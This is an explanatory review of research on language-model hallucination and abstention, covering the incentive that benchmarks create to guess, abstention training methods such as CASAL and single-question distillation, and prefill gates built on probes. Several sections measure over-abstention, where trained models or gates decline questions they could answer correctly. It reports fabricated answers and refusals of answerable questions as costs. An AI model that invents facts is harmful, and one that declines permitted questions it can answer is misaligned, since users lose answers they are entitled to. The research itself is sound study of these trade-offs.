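For birthdays, the theorem's lower bound nearly equals the model's actual error rate. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365.

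A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem still holds for it because its *δ* is close to 1 wherever a typical text would state a date. To abstain on a birthday it has not seen, a model therefore has to depart from the distribution that pretraining fits it to. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. That miscalibration has to come from a step after pretraining.

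They also estimate that, for facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. The exact bound subtracts 2/|*E*|, *δ* and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from this share, where *N* is the number of examples. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples contain a fact that appears only once and *δ* is 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only a million examples, it falls to about 0.08.

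This fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It does not explain why models often invent references to books and articles, whose titles also tend to appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases at storing such titles.

### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

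Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and several known techniques reduce hallucination. The second half of the argument is that developers have little reason to adopt them, because the benchmarks they use to choose data, architectures and algorithms reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may score an honest abstention lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

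Judging models only by accuracy can lead developers to reject a useful technique. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four leading models of late 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of *L* = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so wrong answers must have fallen from about 44% to 14%. The technique prevented about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost. Across the four models, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points and the penalised score rose by 7 to 23 points.

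This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it explains most hallucinations, because developers can resist it. GPT-5-mini abstained often, although SimpleQA accuracy gave OpenAI no reason to train it that way. Kalai and colleagues also propose changing how benchmarks score answers, with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in each question, rather than how models are trained. To fine-tune a model to abstain, a developer would have to go further and include such a penalty in the reward or train the model directly on examples of abstention.

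### Finding out what to decline

Examples of abstention have to be chosen for each model, because one model may know a fact that another doesn't. Training a model on correct answers it doesn't already know can also backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased it later.

In *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early solution, the researchers asked a model each training question and checked its answer. They added a statement of certainty to the training example if the answer was right, or of uncertainty if it was wrong, and trained the model on the result. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yuqing Yang and others, 2023) sampled several answers per question and trained the model to decline questions it got right too rarely. It measured over-abstention separately.

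Large developers have described similar training. In their 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta's researchers say they generated questions from pretraining text, sampled the model's answers and trained it to decline when those answers were consistently wrong. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Any penalty *L* above 0 satisfies it, so the confidence needed to justify an answer could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

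### CASAL, step by step

Yang, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2025) have since tried to train abstention through the model's activations instead of through example answers. They call their method CASAL, for contrastive activation steering for amortized learning, and later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. "Amortized" means that one round of training replaces repeated steering. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

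The method first labels each question by having the model answer it ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The method discards questions with four, five or six right answers.

These labels are suitable if the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is between about 0.43 and 2.33. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time counts as unknown, and declining it makes sense only if *L* is at least 0.3/0.7. One that it gets right 70% of the time counts as known, and answering it makes sense only if *L* is at most 0.7/0.3. If a medical service set *L* at 3, CASAL would train the model to answer some questions that it should decline.

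The second step computes two steering vectors. The vector for unknown questions is the difference in means *v* = *u* − *k*, where *u* and *k* are the averages for unknown and known questions at the last token, after layer 16 of 32. The vector for known questions is −*v*. Each question then gets a target, which is its own activation vector *a* moved in the appropriate direction:

- for an unknown question, *t* = *a* + *αv*;
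- for a known question, *t* = *a* − *αv*.

They set *α* to 4. The averages of the two groups started a distance *v* apart, and the averages of the targets are *v* + 2*αv* = 9*v* apart, so CASAL trains the model to make the gap nine times as wide.

In the third step, a copy of layer 16 learns to produce these targets from the output of layer 15. If *â* is the layer's new output, training minimises

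(average of ‖*t* − *â*‖² over unknown questions) + (average of ‖*t* − *â*‖² over known questions),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences across all 4,096 numbers. Only one weight matrix in the layer needs to change, which is about 1% of the model's weights. The researchers then put the trained layer back into the model. A run takes two to five minutes on a single high-end graphics processor.

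Unlike a fixed steering vector, the trained layer has to work out from the activations which way to push each question. Suppose that among questions with similar activations a share *q* is unknown, counting both groups equally. The output that minimises the squared error is then

*â* = *a* + *α*(2*q* − 1)*v*.

If 90% of the questions are unknown, the ideal push is 80% of full strength towards abstention. At 50% there is no push, and below that the push is towards answering. A single layer can only approximate this rule, but the effect is much like a gate built into the weights. It can only be as selective as the information in the activations allows.

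CASAL's loss does not include the words "I don't know", so the method relies on later layers to turn the change in activations into an abstention, as steering does. Llama 3.1 was a favourable starting point because it already abstained on about a quarter of the questions whose answers it did not know in PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The method may not work on a model like Bielik, which almost never abstained.

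### CASAL against ordinary fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. SFT and DPO used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

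The table gives their results on questions kept out of training. Half of PopQA was used for training and the other half for testing. For TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the training questions were based on Wikipedia and the test questions on other web pages.

| Method | PopQA: unknown questions answered | PopQA: known questions declined | PopQA: accuracy on known questions | TriviaQA: unknown questions answered | TriviaQA: known questions declined | TriviaQA: accuracy on known questions |
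|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

All four methods make the model less likely to answer questions it doesn't know. With CASAL, the share of unknown PopQA questions that the model answered fell from 74% to 23%. The other three methods came within 1.5 points of that, a difference about the size of the reported margins of error. On TriviaQA, CASAL had the advantage of declining fewer known questions.

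CASAL's clearer advantage is that it needs less training data and computation. With 640 training questions, it reduced hallucination at least as much as the other methods did with 12,800. One likely reason is that each question provides a target for thousands of activations at a point where the model already distinguishes known from unknown questions, whereas an example reply provides only a few words. Yang and colleagues calculate that CASAL needs about a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token. That figure covers only the third step and omits the pass through the first 16 layers that collects the activations, so the total reduction is smaller.

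The comparison is not fully documented. The appendix on the other methods describes DPO's preferred reply as one that does not refuse and the rejected reply as one that does. Taken literally, this would train the model to stop abstaining, yet DPO tripled abstention on unknown PopQA questions, so the description must be incomplete. The appendix also omits the reward used for GRPO. That reward determines how readily the trained model abstains, so a different one could change GRPO's place in the table.

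CASAL had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 68.0%, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.5% to 77.0%. The method also worked on a model that answers questions about images and on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. With images of dishes, though, the model declined to answer 25% of known questions, up from 14%.

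### What CASAL costs

Yang and colleagues' claim that CASAL does not degrade performance on known questions holds in their main results for TriviaQA and EntityQA (Ferrando and colleagues' questions about players, films, cities and songs), but not for PopQA. Accuracy on known PopQA questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1%, or to 84.3% in the split shown above. With DPO, it was 90.3% in the main comparison.

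Most of these lost answers probably became wrong answers rather than abstentions. In the split above, accuracy on known PopQA questions fell by 6.8 points, while the share of them the model declined to answer rose by only 0.9 points. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering towards "unknown" interferes with retrieving facts, and a layer that wrongly pushes some known questions towards "unknown" could have the same effect.

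How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. Of the PopQA questions that Yang and colleagues labelled, 26% were known and 74% unknown. If the held-out half has the same mix, CASAL prevented about 37 answers to unknown questions per 100 questions and lost only about 2 right answers to known ones. But 73% of the labelled TriviaQA web questions were known, and there CASAL prevented 4.9 answers to unknown questions per 100 and lost 4.2 right answers to known ones. At *L* = 1, that gain and loss nearly cancel out even if every lost answer became an abstention, and CASAL does net harm if many became wrong answers instead. A service whose users mostly ask about well-known things could easily be worse off with CASAL.

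The questions that CASAL left out, which the model answered correctly four to six times out of ten, make up only 5% of PopQA, 7% of TriviaQA and 3% of EntityQA, so including them would not change the averages much. But the decision to abstain is hardest on these questions, and the published results do not show how the trained model handles them.

The scoring was also crude. A reply counted as an abstention if it contained any of a list of phrases, and as accurate if it contained the right answer. On known PopQA questions, the untrained model scored 18% for abstention and 91% for accuracy, so at least 9% of its replies must have counted as both. The printed list includes "difficult to", which can easily occur in a real answer, but not "unable to verify", which opens many of the sample abstentions. A reply to an unknown question counted as a hallucination if it contained none of the phrases,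 even if it was right. Some replies really do mix abstention with an answer, such as one in which the trained model could not find the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy" and then attributed it to the wrong band. Such errors are too small to explain the large changes in the table, but differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

The claim that CASAL transfers to new kinds of question has a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, tested it on EntityQA, and reported that hallucination fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the starting figures, 50.74% for hallucination and 95.82% for accuracy, match the ones they give elsewhere for the TriviaQA web questions, while their main results put the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA at 88.59%. Both the September and December 2025 versions contain this apparent copying error, so neither shows how much hallucination fell on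 EntityQA. In the same table, the trained model's hallucination rate on TriviaQA changed from 28.83% in September to 18.23% in December, while all the other CASAL results stayed the same.

The trained models can be compared without the starting figures. On EntityQA, CASAL's hallucination rate of 11.7% was well below those of SFT (23.1%) and DPO (18.3%), and close to GRPO's 12.8%. CASAL also declined the fewest questions whose answers the model knew. If the rest of the table is right, these results suggest that CASAL transfers at least as well as the alternatives.

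### CASAL against steering at run time

CASAL and contrastive activation addition, a standard method of steering with a difference in means, reduced hallucination about equally on unknown questions. On known questions, steering at layer 30 reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 10%, whereas CASAL preserved accuracy much better in the middle layers.

The contrast at layer 30 is less dramatic than it looks, because both methods reduced hallucination most between layers 10 and 20, and a fair test would compare each at its best layer. The paper also reports its results inconsistently. CASAL's accuracy in the middle layers is above 80% according to the text, but about 70 to 80% according to the caption of the same graph. Steering in later layers greatly increases abstention on known questions according to the text, but the rate is low for both methods according to the caption. There is still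 good reason to expect CASAL to be more selective, since its layer can push known and unknown questions in opposite directions. However, a gate on the steering vector could remove much of the difference.

### Training on a single question

If a model already has most of what it needs to abstain, very little training might be enough. Li and Gu (2026) tested this in *AbstentionOPSD* with Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their training question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The question has no answer because it doesn't give the initial rate.

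Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was tested on 404 unanswerable questions. Its written reasoning identified the gap in nearly four out of five cases. In 43% of those cases, the model then made up an assumption and answered anyway.

The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and has a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it is not. The student gets the question without the instruction and writes 32 replies. At every token of every reply, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

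*D* = sum over tokens of (student's probability) × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability).

If the two copies give the same probabilities, *D* is 0. Suppose instead that there are only two ways to continue, and the student gives 90% to guessing and 10% to abstaining, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. Then *D* = 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average of *D*, so most of the change comes from the points where the student goes on guessing and the teacher would stop. Li and Gu repeated this ten times with the same payphone question, and they didn't need a correct answer or a label marking the question as unanswerable.

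They tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, some of them from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that call for abstention. The counts below for Qwen3-4B are calculated from their percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right answers (of 340 answerable) | Abstentions (of 404 unanswerable) | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 308 | 190 | 0 |
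| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 307 | 302 | 2 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 306 | 310 | 3 |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable questions | 303 | 337 | 4 |
| Trained on the payphone question | 296 | 348 | 11 |

Training with the single question added 158 correct abstentions and lost 12 right answers, nearly all of which became abstentions. When the model had identified the problem, it still answered only 4.5% of the time, down from 43%. Its replies to unanswerable questions became about half as long. A linear probe fitted before training separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well afterwards, with an average AUROC of 0.957 before and 0.955 after. The training therefore seems to have changed what the model does with the information and not the information itself, as we would expect if the case for fine-tuning is right.

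A control experiment supports this reading. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone question and trained on that version, the benefit disappeared. Five short non-mathematical questions, each lacking necessary information, still raised overall accuracy from 67% to an average of 81%.

However, the payphone question was an unusually good choice. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable questions by how much the student and teacher disagreed before training, then trained a separate model on each of six. The two top-ranked questions and two from the middle gave an overall accuracy of 82 to 84%, about the same as putting the instruction in the prompt (82%). The two from the bottom gave little or no benefit. The payphone question gave 87% but ranked only 541st, so no one using the ranking would have chosen it. A typical good example seems to move the effect of the instruction into the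 weights without improving on it much. That is still useful, because users then don't have to include the instruction.

The side effects depend on the model and on when training stops. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 4-billion one and declined 2.6% of the answerable questions. The 1.7-billion one reached 80% overall accuracy after four training steps but fell to 73% by the tenth, below the 76% it achieved with the instruction alone. Training did not reduce safety refusals. In a test of 128 requests, the trained 4-billion-parameter model refused 98% of the harmful ones, up from 94% before training, and none of the harmless ones.

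A careful reader can see that the payphone question is missing a number, but can't tell from a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace whether a model has learned the answer. Li and Gu found that longer training raised over-abstention on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a gap in the question. Their method also needs a model that already abstains to some extent when instructed to. For factual errors that neither the instructed copy nor the activations reveal, they suggest using a stronger teacher or checking the answer against retrieved documents.

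## The case for a gate that acts before the first word

Steering and fine-tuning try to make the model write "I don't know". Supporters of gating argue that software can instead read the familiarity signal during prefill and, when a name looks unfamiliar, stop the question before the model writes a word. This would work even for a model like Bielik, which almost never abstains, and it would not damage the answers it lets through. The argument is convincing for unfamiliar names, but the threshold is hard to set. When users mostly ask about things the model knows, even a very accurate gate stops many questions it should have let through.

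### What a gate does

The software runs the prefill as usual, copies some of the activations and computes a score from them. If the score is below a threshold, the model writes its answer. Otherwise the software can print a fixed abstention, search for documents and add them to the prompt, pass the question to a person, or switch on a steering vector. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses a similar rule to trigger a search, but its score comes from a short draft of the answer instead of the prefill.

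Brzezinka proposes a prefill gate for Polish services and warns that the gate would score obscure people and invented ones similarly. The software should therefore not tell a user that a person doesn't exist. A search suits both cases, since it may find the obscure person and should find nothing about the invented one.

A gate leaves the weights alone, so for every question that passes, the model computes the same probabilities as it would without the gate. Training with CASAL probably turned some right answers into wrong ones. A gate that abstains can withhold a right answer, but it can't make the model give a wrong one instead. An engineer can also change the gate's threshold in seconds, and use a stricter one for medical questions than for a quiz.

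A gate adds very little computation. A linear probe on the 11-billion-parameter Bielik uses 4,096 multiplications per question, while the model uses roughly 11 billion for each token. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a similar probe, which reads finished answers, takes under half a millisecond. When a gate stops a question, it also saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) takes the gate's score from the same pass that produces the answer. The test counted a response as correct if the model answered an answerable question correctly or abstained on an unanswerable one. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, adding the gate to the model's own abstentions raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 80% on one dataset and from 67% to 75% on another. On two harder datasets, the gate made almost no difference.

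### A trained probe

A linear probe gives the most accurate score for unfamiliar names. An engineer trains the probe on labelled names and then usually applies Platt scaling to its score *s*. This fits a slope *A* and an offset *B* on separate examples so that σ(*As* + *B*) matches the observed frequencies as closely as possible. If *A* is positive, the scaling preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

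Brzezinka's follow-up study compared several scores on a harder test than telling famous athletes from invented ones. For each model, it used 240 real names of people and cities, ranging from famous to almost unknown, and 80 invented names of about the same length in tokens. None of these names were in the probe's training data. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating real names from invented ones.

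| Score | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Dispersion of activations | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| First-token entropy | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The probe did better than the other methods on every model, including a method that generates five answers and compares their meanings. Part of its success may come from the spelling of the names, because a classifier given only the letters of each name scored 0.79.

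A gate meant to catch wrong answers in general needs more than this. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tried to predict errors on ordinary questions from three datasets. A linear probe on the average of the last layer's activations had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.70. Their attention probe learns a vector *q* and gives each prompt position *j* the weight

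*wⱼ* = exp(*q* · *hⱼ*) / Σ exp(*q* · *hₖ*),

so that a few informative words can count for more than the rest. They also replaced the usual right-or-wrong training label with the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. A question the model gets wrong seven times out of ten thus has a target of 0.7, whereas a single answer would have made it 0 or 1. With both changes the AUROC rose to between 0.59 and 0.86. Detectors that read the finished answer were still usually better.

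### Dispersion

The Bielik study's second kind of score measures how widely activity is spread across a layer. The idea comes from physics: recalling something familiar might produce compact activity in a few units, while an unfamiliar name might produce a diffuse pattern. Let *a* be the list of activations inside one layer's multilayer perceptron at the last token of the prompt. Each unit's share of the activity is

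*pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σ *aⱼ*²,

and the study summarises these shares with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy *S*:

IPR = Σ *pᵢ*², *S* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

In a layer with four units and activations (3, 1, 1, 1), the squared activations are 9, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 12, so the shares are 0.75 and three times 0.083, and the IPR is 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0069, or about 0.58. If the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 0.25 and the IPR is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. 1/IPR can be read as the effective number of active units, which is about 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Unlike the IPR, entropy is higher for the even pattern (1.39) than for the concentrated one (0.84), using natural logarithms.

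On famous and invented athletes, the better of the two statistics, entropy and IPR, had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 in every Bielik model. Entropy was better in the three smaller models and IPR in the largest. Neither statistic uses trained weights, so both are attractive when there is no labelled data. But Brzezinka still used labelled names to choose the best layer and statistic for each model. In a split-half test like the one for the probes, the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.93 to 0.97.

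The scores also depend on the clipping threshold. A few activations can be enormous whatever the prompt, so Brzezinka clipped every value above the 99th percentile before computing the shares. In the smallest Bielik, entropy at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.94 with this threshold but only 0.51, about chance, with clipping at the 95th percentile. Another layer still reached 0.91 at the 95th percentile, but an engineer would have had to find it. On the harder set of names, dispersion reached only 0.66 to 0.75, and the trained probe is clearly the better choice where labels exist.

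### First-token entropy

If one token has nearly all the probability at the end of prefill, the model is confident about how to begin its answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities *qᵢ* to add up to 1, and compute

*φ* = 1 − *H* / log 100, where *H* = −Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*.

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability. It falls to 0.85 when two tokens have half each, and to 0.5 when ten tokens are equally likely.

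Gabriel and Wang tested *φ* on 2,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.82. A standard method that samples ten more answers and groups them by meaning scored 0.79 and required eleven times as much generation. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safest to say that *φ* was about as good.

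The score was much worse at recognising invented names, as the table above shows, and for Qwen3-14B it did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that a reply to "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?" will probably begin by repeating the name, which is easy to predict whether or not the model knows the person, while a reply to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" can begin with the fact itself. Gabriel and Wang partly avoid this problem by skipping punctuation and stock openings such as "Answer:" and scoring the first token with real content. The gate may then have to act a few tokens into the reply instead of before the first word. The score also misses confident errors, since a model can give one wrong name nearly all the probability.

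### A gate for database questions

The most developed prefill gate is for database questions. Many companies use language models to translate employees' questions into SQL, the database query language. If the database lacks the necessary information, the model may still write a query that runs and returns a plausible but irrelevant figure. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that estimates the probability that a question is answerable and blocks the question if that probability is below a threshold. The paper treats questions about missing data, ambiguous questions and requests for opinions as unanswerable.

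A database prompt mostly describes tables and columns, and a single missing column may be the only evidence that a question is unanswerable. The researchers therefore used a larger probe, with 19 million parameters, which is still less than 0.3% of the size of the model. The probe takes the activations of every token at a middle layer and shortens each vector from 4,096 numbers to 512. It then passes the vectors through four small transformer layers. Each layer has the usual attention and perceptron blocks, plus a third block that multiplies features by learned, input-dependent factors and can so suppress irrelevant parts of the description. The probe then averages over all tokens and computes a probability.

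They trained a separate probe for each of four datasets and tested each one on 300 questions. AMBROSIA and TriageSQL contain database questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and the fourth dataset is a private collection of Chinese business questions. The measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the detector flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The results below are in per cent, and every row except the last is for Qwen3-8B.

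| Method | Business data | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Smaller neural probe on the last token (SAPLMA) | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| The model's own true-or-false judgement | 68.1 | 60.2 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| Instruction to DeepSeek-Chat, another model | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

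LatentRefusal had the best average, and the result with Llama 3.1 8B was almost the same (88.5). LatentRefusal's lead over the smaller probe comes mainly from SQuAD 2.0 and TriageSQL. With 300 test questions, the differences of about a point on the other two datasets could easily be chance. On TriageSQL, a plain linear probe reached only 70.4, which supports using the more complex design for long prompts.

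F1 makes weak detectors look better than they are. If half of the test questions should be flagged, flagging every question gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. The sampling method's 66.6 on TriageSQL is therefore no better than flagging every question, and the linear probe's 70.4 is only slightly better.

The published figures also don't show which kind of error the gate mostly made. On TriageSQL, LatentRefusal had a precision of 77.2%, a recall of 99.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, which implies that the two classes were about equally large and that the gate misclassified about 30% of one of them. Ren and colleagues code answerable questions as 1 but call the task refusal detection, so it is unclear which class that was. The gate either stopped about 30% of the answerable questions or let through about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

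The gate is fast, taking 54 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor, of which the probe accounted for about 2. The sampling method took 740 milliseconds according to the paper's text, or ten runs of 52 milliseconds according to its table. But the gate and the answer must share a prefill for the added time to be only about 2 milliseconds. The prompt in the paper's appendix contains instructions and criteria for judging whether a question is answerable. A system that then writes SQL from a different prompt needs a second prefill, so the gate adds closer to 54 milliseconds to each question that passes.

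The comparison omits an obvious alternative, Qwen3-8B with an ordinary instruction to abstain when unsure. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made that comparison with four other models on mathematics, reading and general questions. Their gate raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over the plain model, but a one-line instruction to abstain beat the gate by 5 to 9 points. The instruction is therefore worth trying before a gate.

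### How many stops are mistakes?

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 are about unfamiliar entities. Its gate catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. It fires 95 + 45 = 140 times, and 45 of those stops, or 32%, are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were about unfamiliar entities, the same gate would fire about 59 times and be wrong in about 50 of them. Mistakes make up a larger share of the stops in the second case, even though the gate is equally accurate, because there are far more familiar questions for every unfamiliar one.

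To see what the threshold does, assume that the gate's scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A gate with these error rates then has an AUROC of 0.99, about the same as the Bielik probes on famous and invented names. Assume also that the model answers 80% of the familiar questions correctly and none of the unfamiliar ones, and that it abstains whenever the gate flags a question. Scoring follows the earlier rule with penalty *L*.

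| Unfamiliar questions stopped (of 100) | Other questions stopped (of 900) | Total stops | Mistaken stops | Total score, *L* = 1 | Total score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0 | 0 | none | 440 | −120 |
| 80 | 6 | 86 | 7% | 516 | 119 |
| 90 | 20 | 110 | 18% | 518 | 146 |
| 95 | 45 | 140 | 32% | 508 | 156 |
| 99 | 151 | 250 | 60% | 448 | 147 |

Every setting beats having no gate, but going from the setting that catches 95 unfamiliar questions to the one that catches 99 also stops 106 more familiar ones. Of the four settings, the one that catches 90 is best at *L* = 1 and the one that catches 95 is best at *L* = 3. If the gate triggers a search instead of an abstention, a mistaken stop causes little more than a short delay, so a stricter setting makes sense.

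These results depend on an excellent detector. With an AUROC of 0.90, typical of the probes on the harder set of names, a gate that caught 95 of the unfamiliar questions would also stop about 390 of the other 900. This figure somewhat overstates the harm, because the harder set counts an almost unknown village as familiar, and a model may well be unable to answer questions about it correctly.

A probe's probabilities reflect the mix of examples in its training data, so a threshold of 50% can be wrong when real questions have a different mix. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar names gives a new name a 90% chance of being unfamiliar, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 10% of real questions are about unfamiliar names, multiplying these odds by 0.1/0.9 corrects them to 1 to 1, so the real chance is 50%.

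The gate's threshold then depends on the penalty, *L*. If *u* is the real chance that the name is unfamiliar, the chance of a right answer in the example is 0.8 × (1 − *u*), and abstaining is better when that chance is below *L*/(1 + *L*). The gate should therefore stop a question when *u* is above 37.5% if *L* = 1, or above 6.25% if *L* = 3. On the probe's uncorrected scale, these thresholds are 84% and 37.5%.

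An engineer should collect and label a few hundred real questions, then choose the threshold that either gives the best score or catches the most unfamiliar questions while keeping mistaken stops below a fixed limit. Borrowing a threshold from other data is risky. Kamiński and colleagues found for two models that a borrowed threshold stopped 94 to 99% of mathematics questions and none of the questions about a reading passage, although about half the questions in each group were unanswerable.

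### What a gate leaves undone

Like steering, most gates need access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't build one. Ren and colleagues had banks in mind, which often run models on their own machines for privacy. First-token entropy is the easiest of the three scores to use through such a service because it needs only the output probabilities.

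Each model also needs its own probe and threshold, because the activations of two models have different meanings and often different lengths. LatentRefusal has to be retrained for each new field, which takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor. The labelling is likely to cost more than the computing.

A gate based on familiarity serves some users worse than others. Brzezinka points out that it makes the model abstain more often on obscure subjects, so someone who asks about a village or a minor writer will get fewer answers than someone who asks about a capital city. Using search to answer such questions reduces the problem.

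Answers that pass the gate still contain whatever errors the model would have made without it. Without a gate, Bielik-11B gave mostly wrong answers for 84% of the 320 names in the follow-up study. Brzezinka ranked the names by the probe's score and averaged the error rate over every level of coverage, from answering only the most familiar name to answering them all. The average was still 70%. A question about a familiar name can pass the gate even when the model doesn't know the answer, as with the question about Karpathy's papers.

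Gating also does not make the model itself more honest. If another company runs the same weights without the gate, the model will invent a career for Roman Lewandowicz just as before. Even with the gate, a score computed from the prompt cannot catch a non-existent person the model first mentions halfway through a long answer.

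## The case that detecting ignorance does not give control over it

A gate does not reduce the underlying model's tendency to invent answers. Changing the model itself would require using the information that a probe reads to alter the answer, and sceptics doubt that this works in general. They cite experiments in which a probe separated real from invented names perfectly, but steering along a direction that separated them equally well had no effect or increased invention. These results show that a high AUROC is not evidence of control. But experiments with carefully matched questions count against the stronger claim that a direction which detects unfamiliar names cannot make a model abstain. In those experiments, steering along the direction increased abstention, though it did so on answerable questions too.

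### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the same small model that Ferrando and colleagues had steered with autoencoder features. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards. A single attention head did equally well and also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones (0.993). The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

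The researchers then computed the difference in means between the two groups. This direction also had an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model abstain less and invent more. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to 50 times did not change abstention. Neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups.

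To explain this, Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between directions that detect invented names and a direction that produces refusals. (The refusals here are abstentions, but "refusal direction" is the usual name.) The standard measure is the cosine:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If both directions have length 1, moving the activations one unit along one direction moves them by the cosine along the other. With a cosine of 0.12, adding 15 units along the detecting direction moves the activations only 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 units along the refusal direction.

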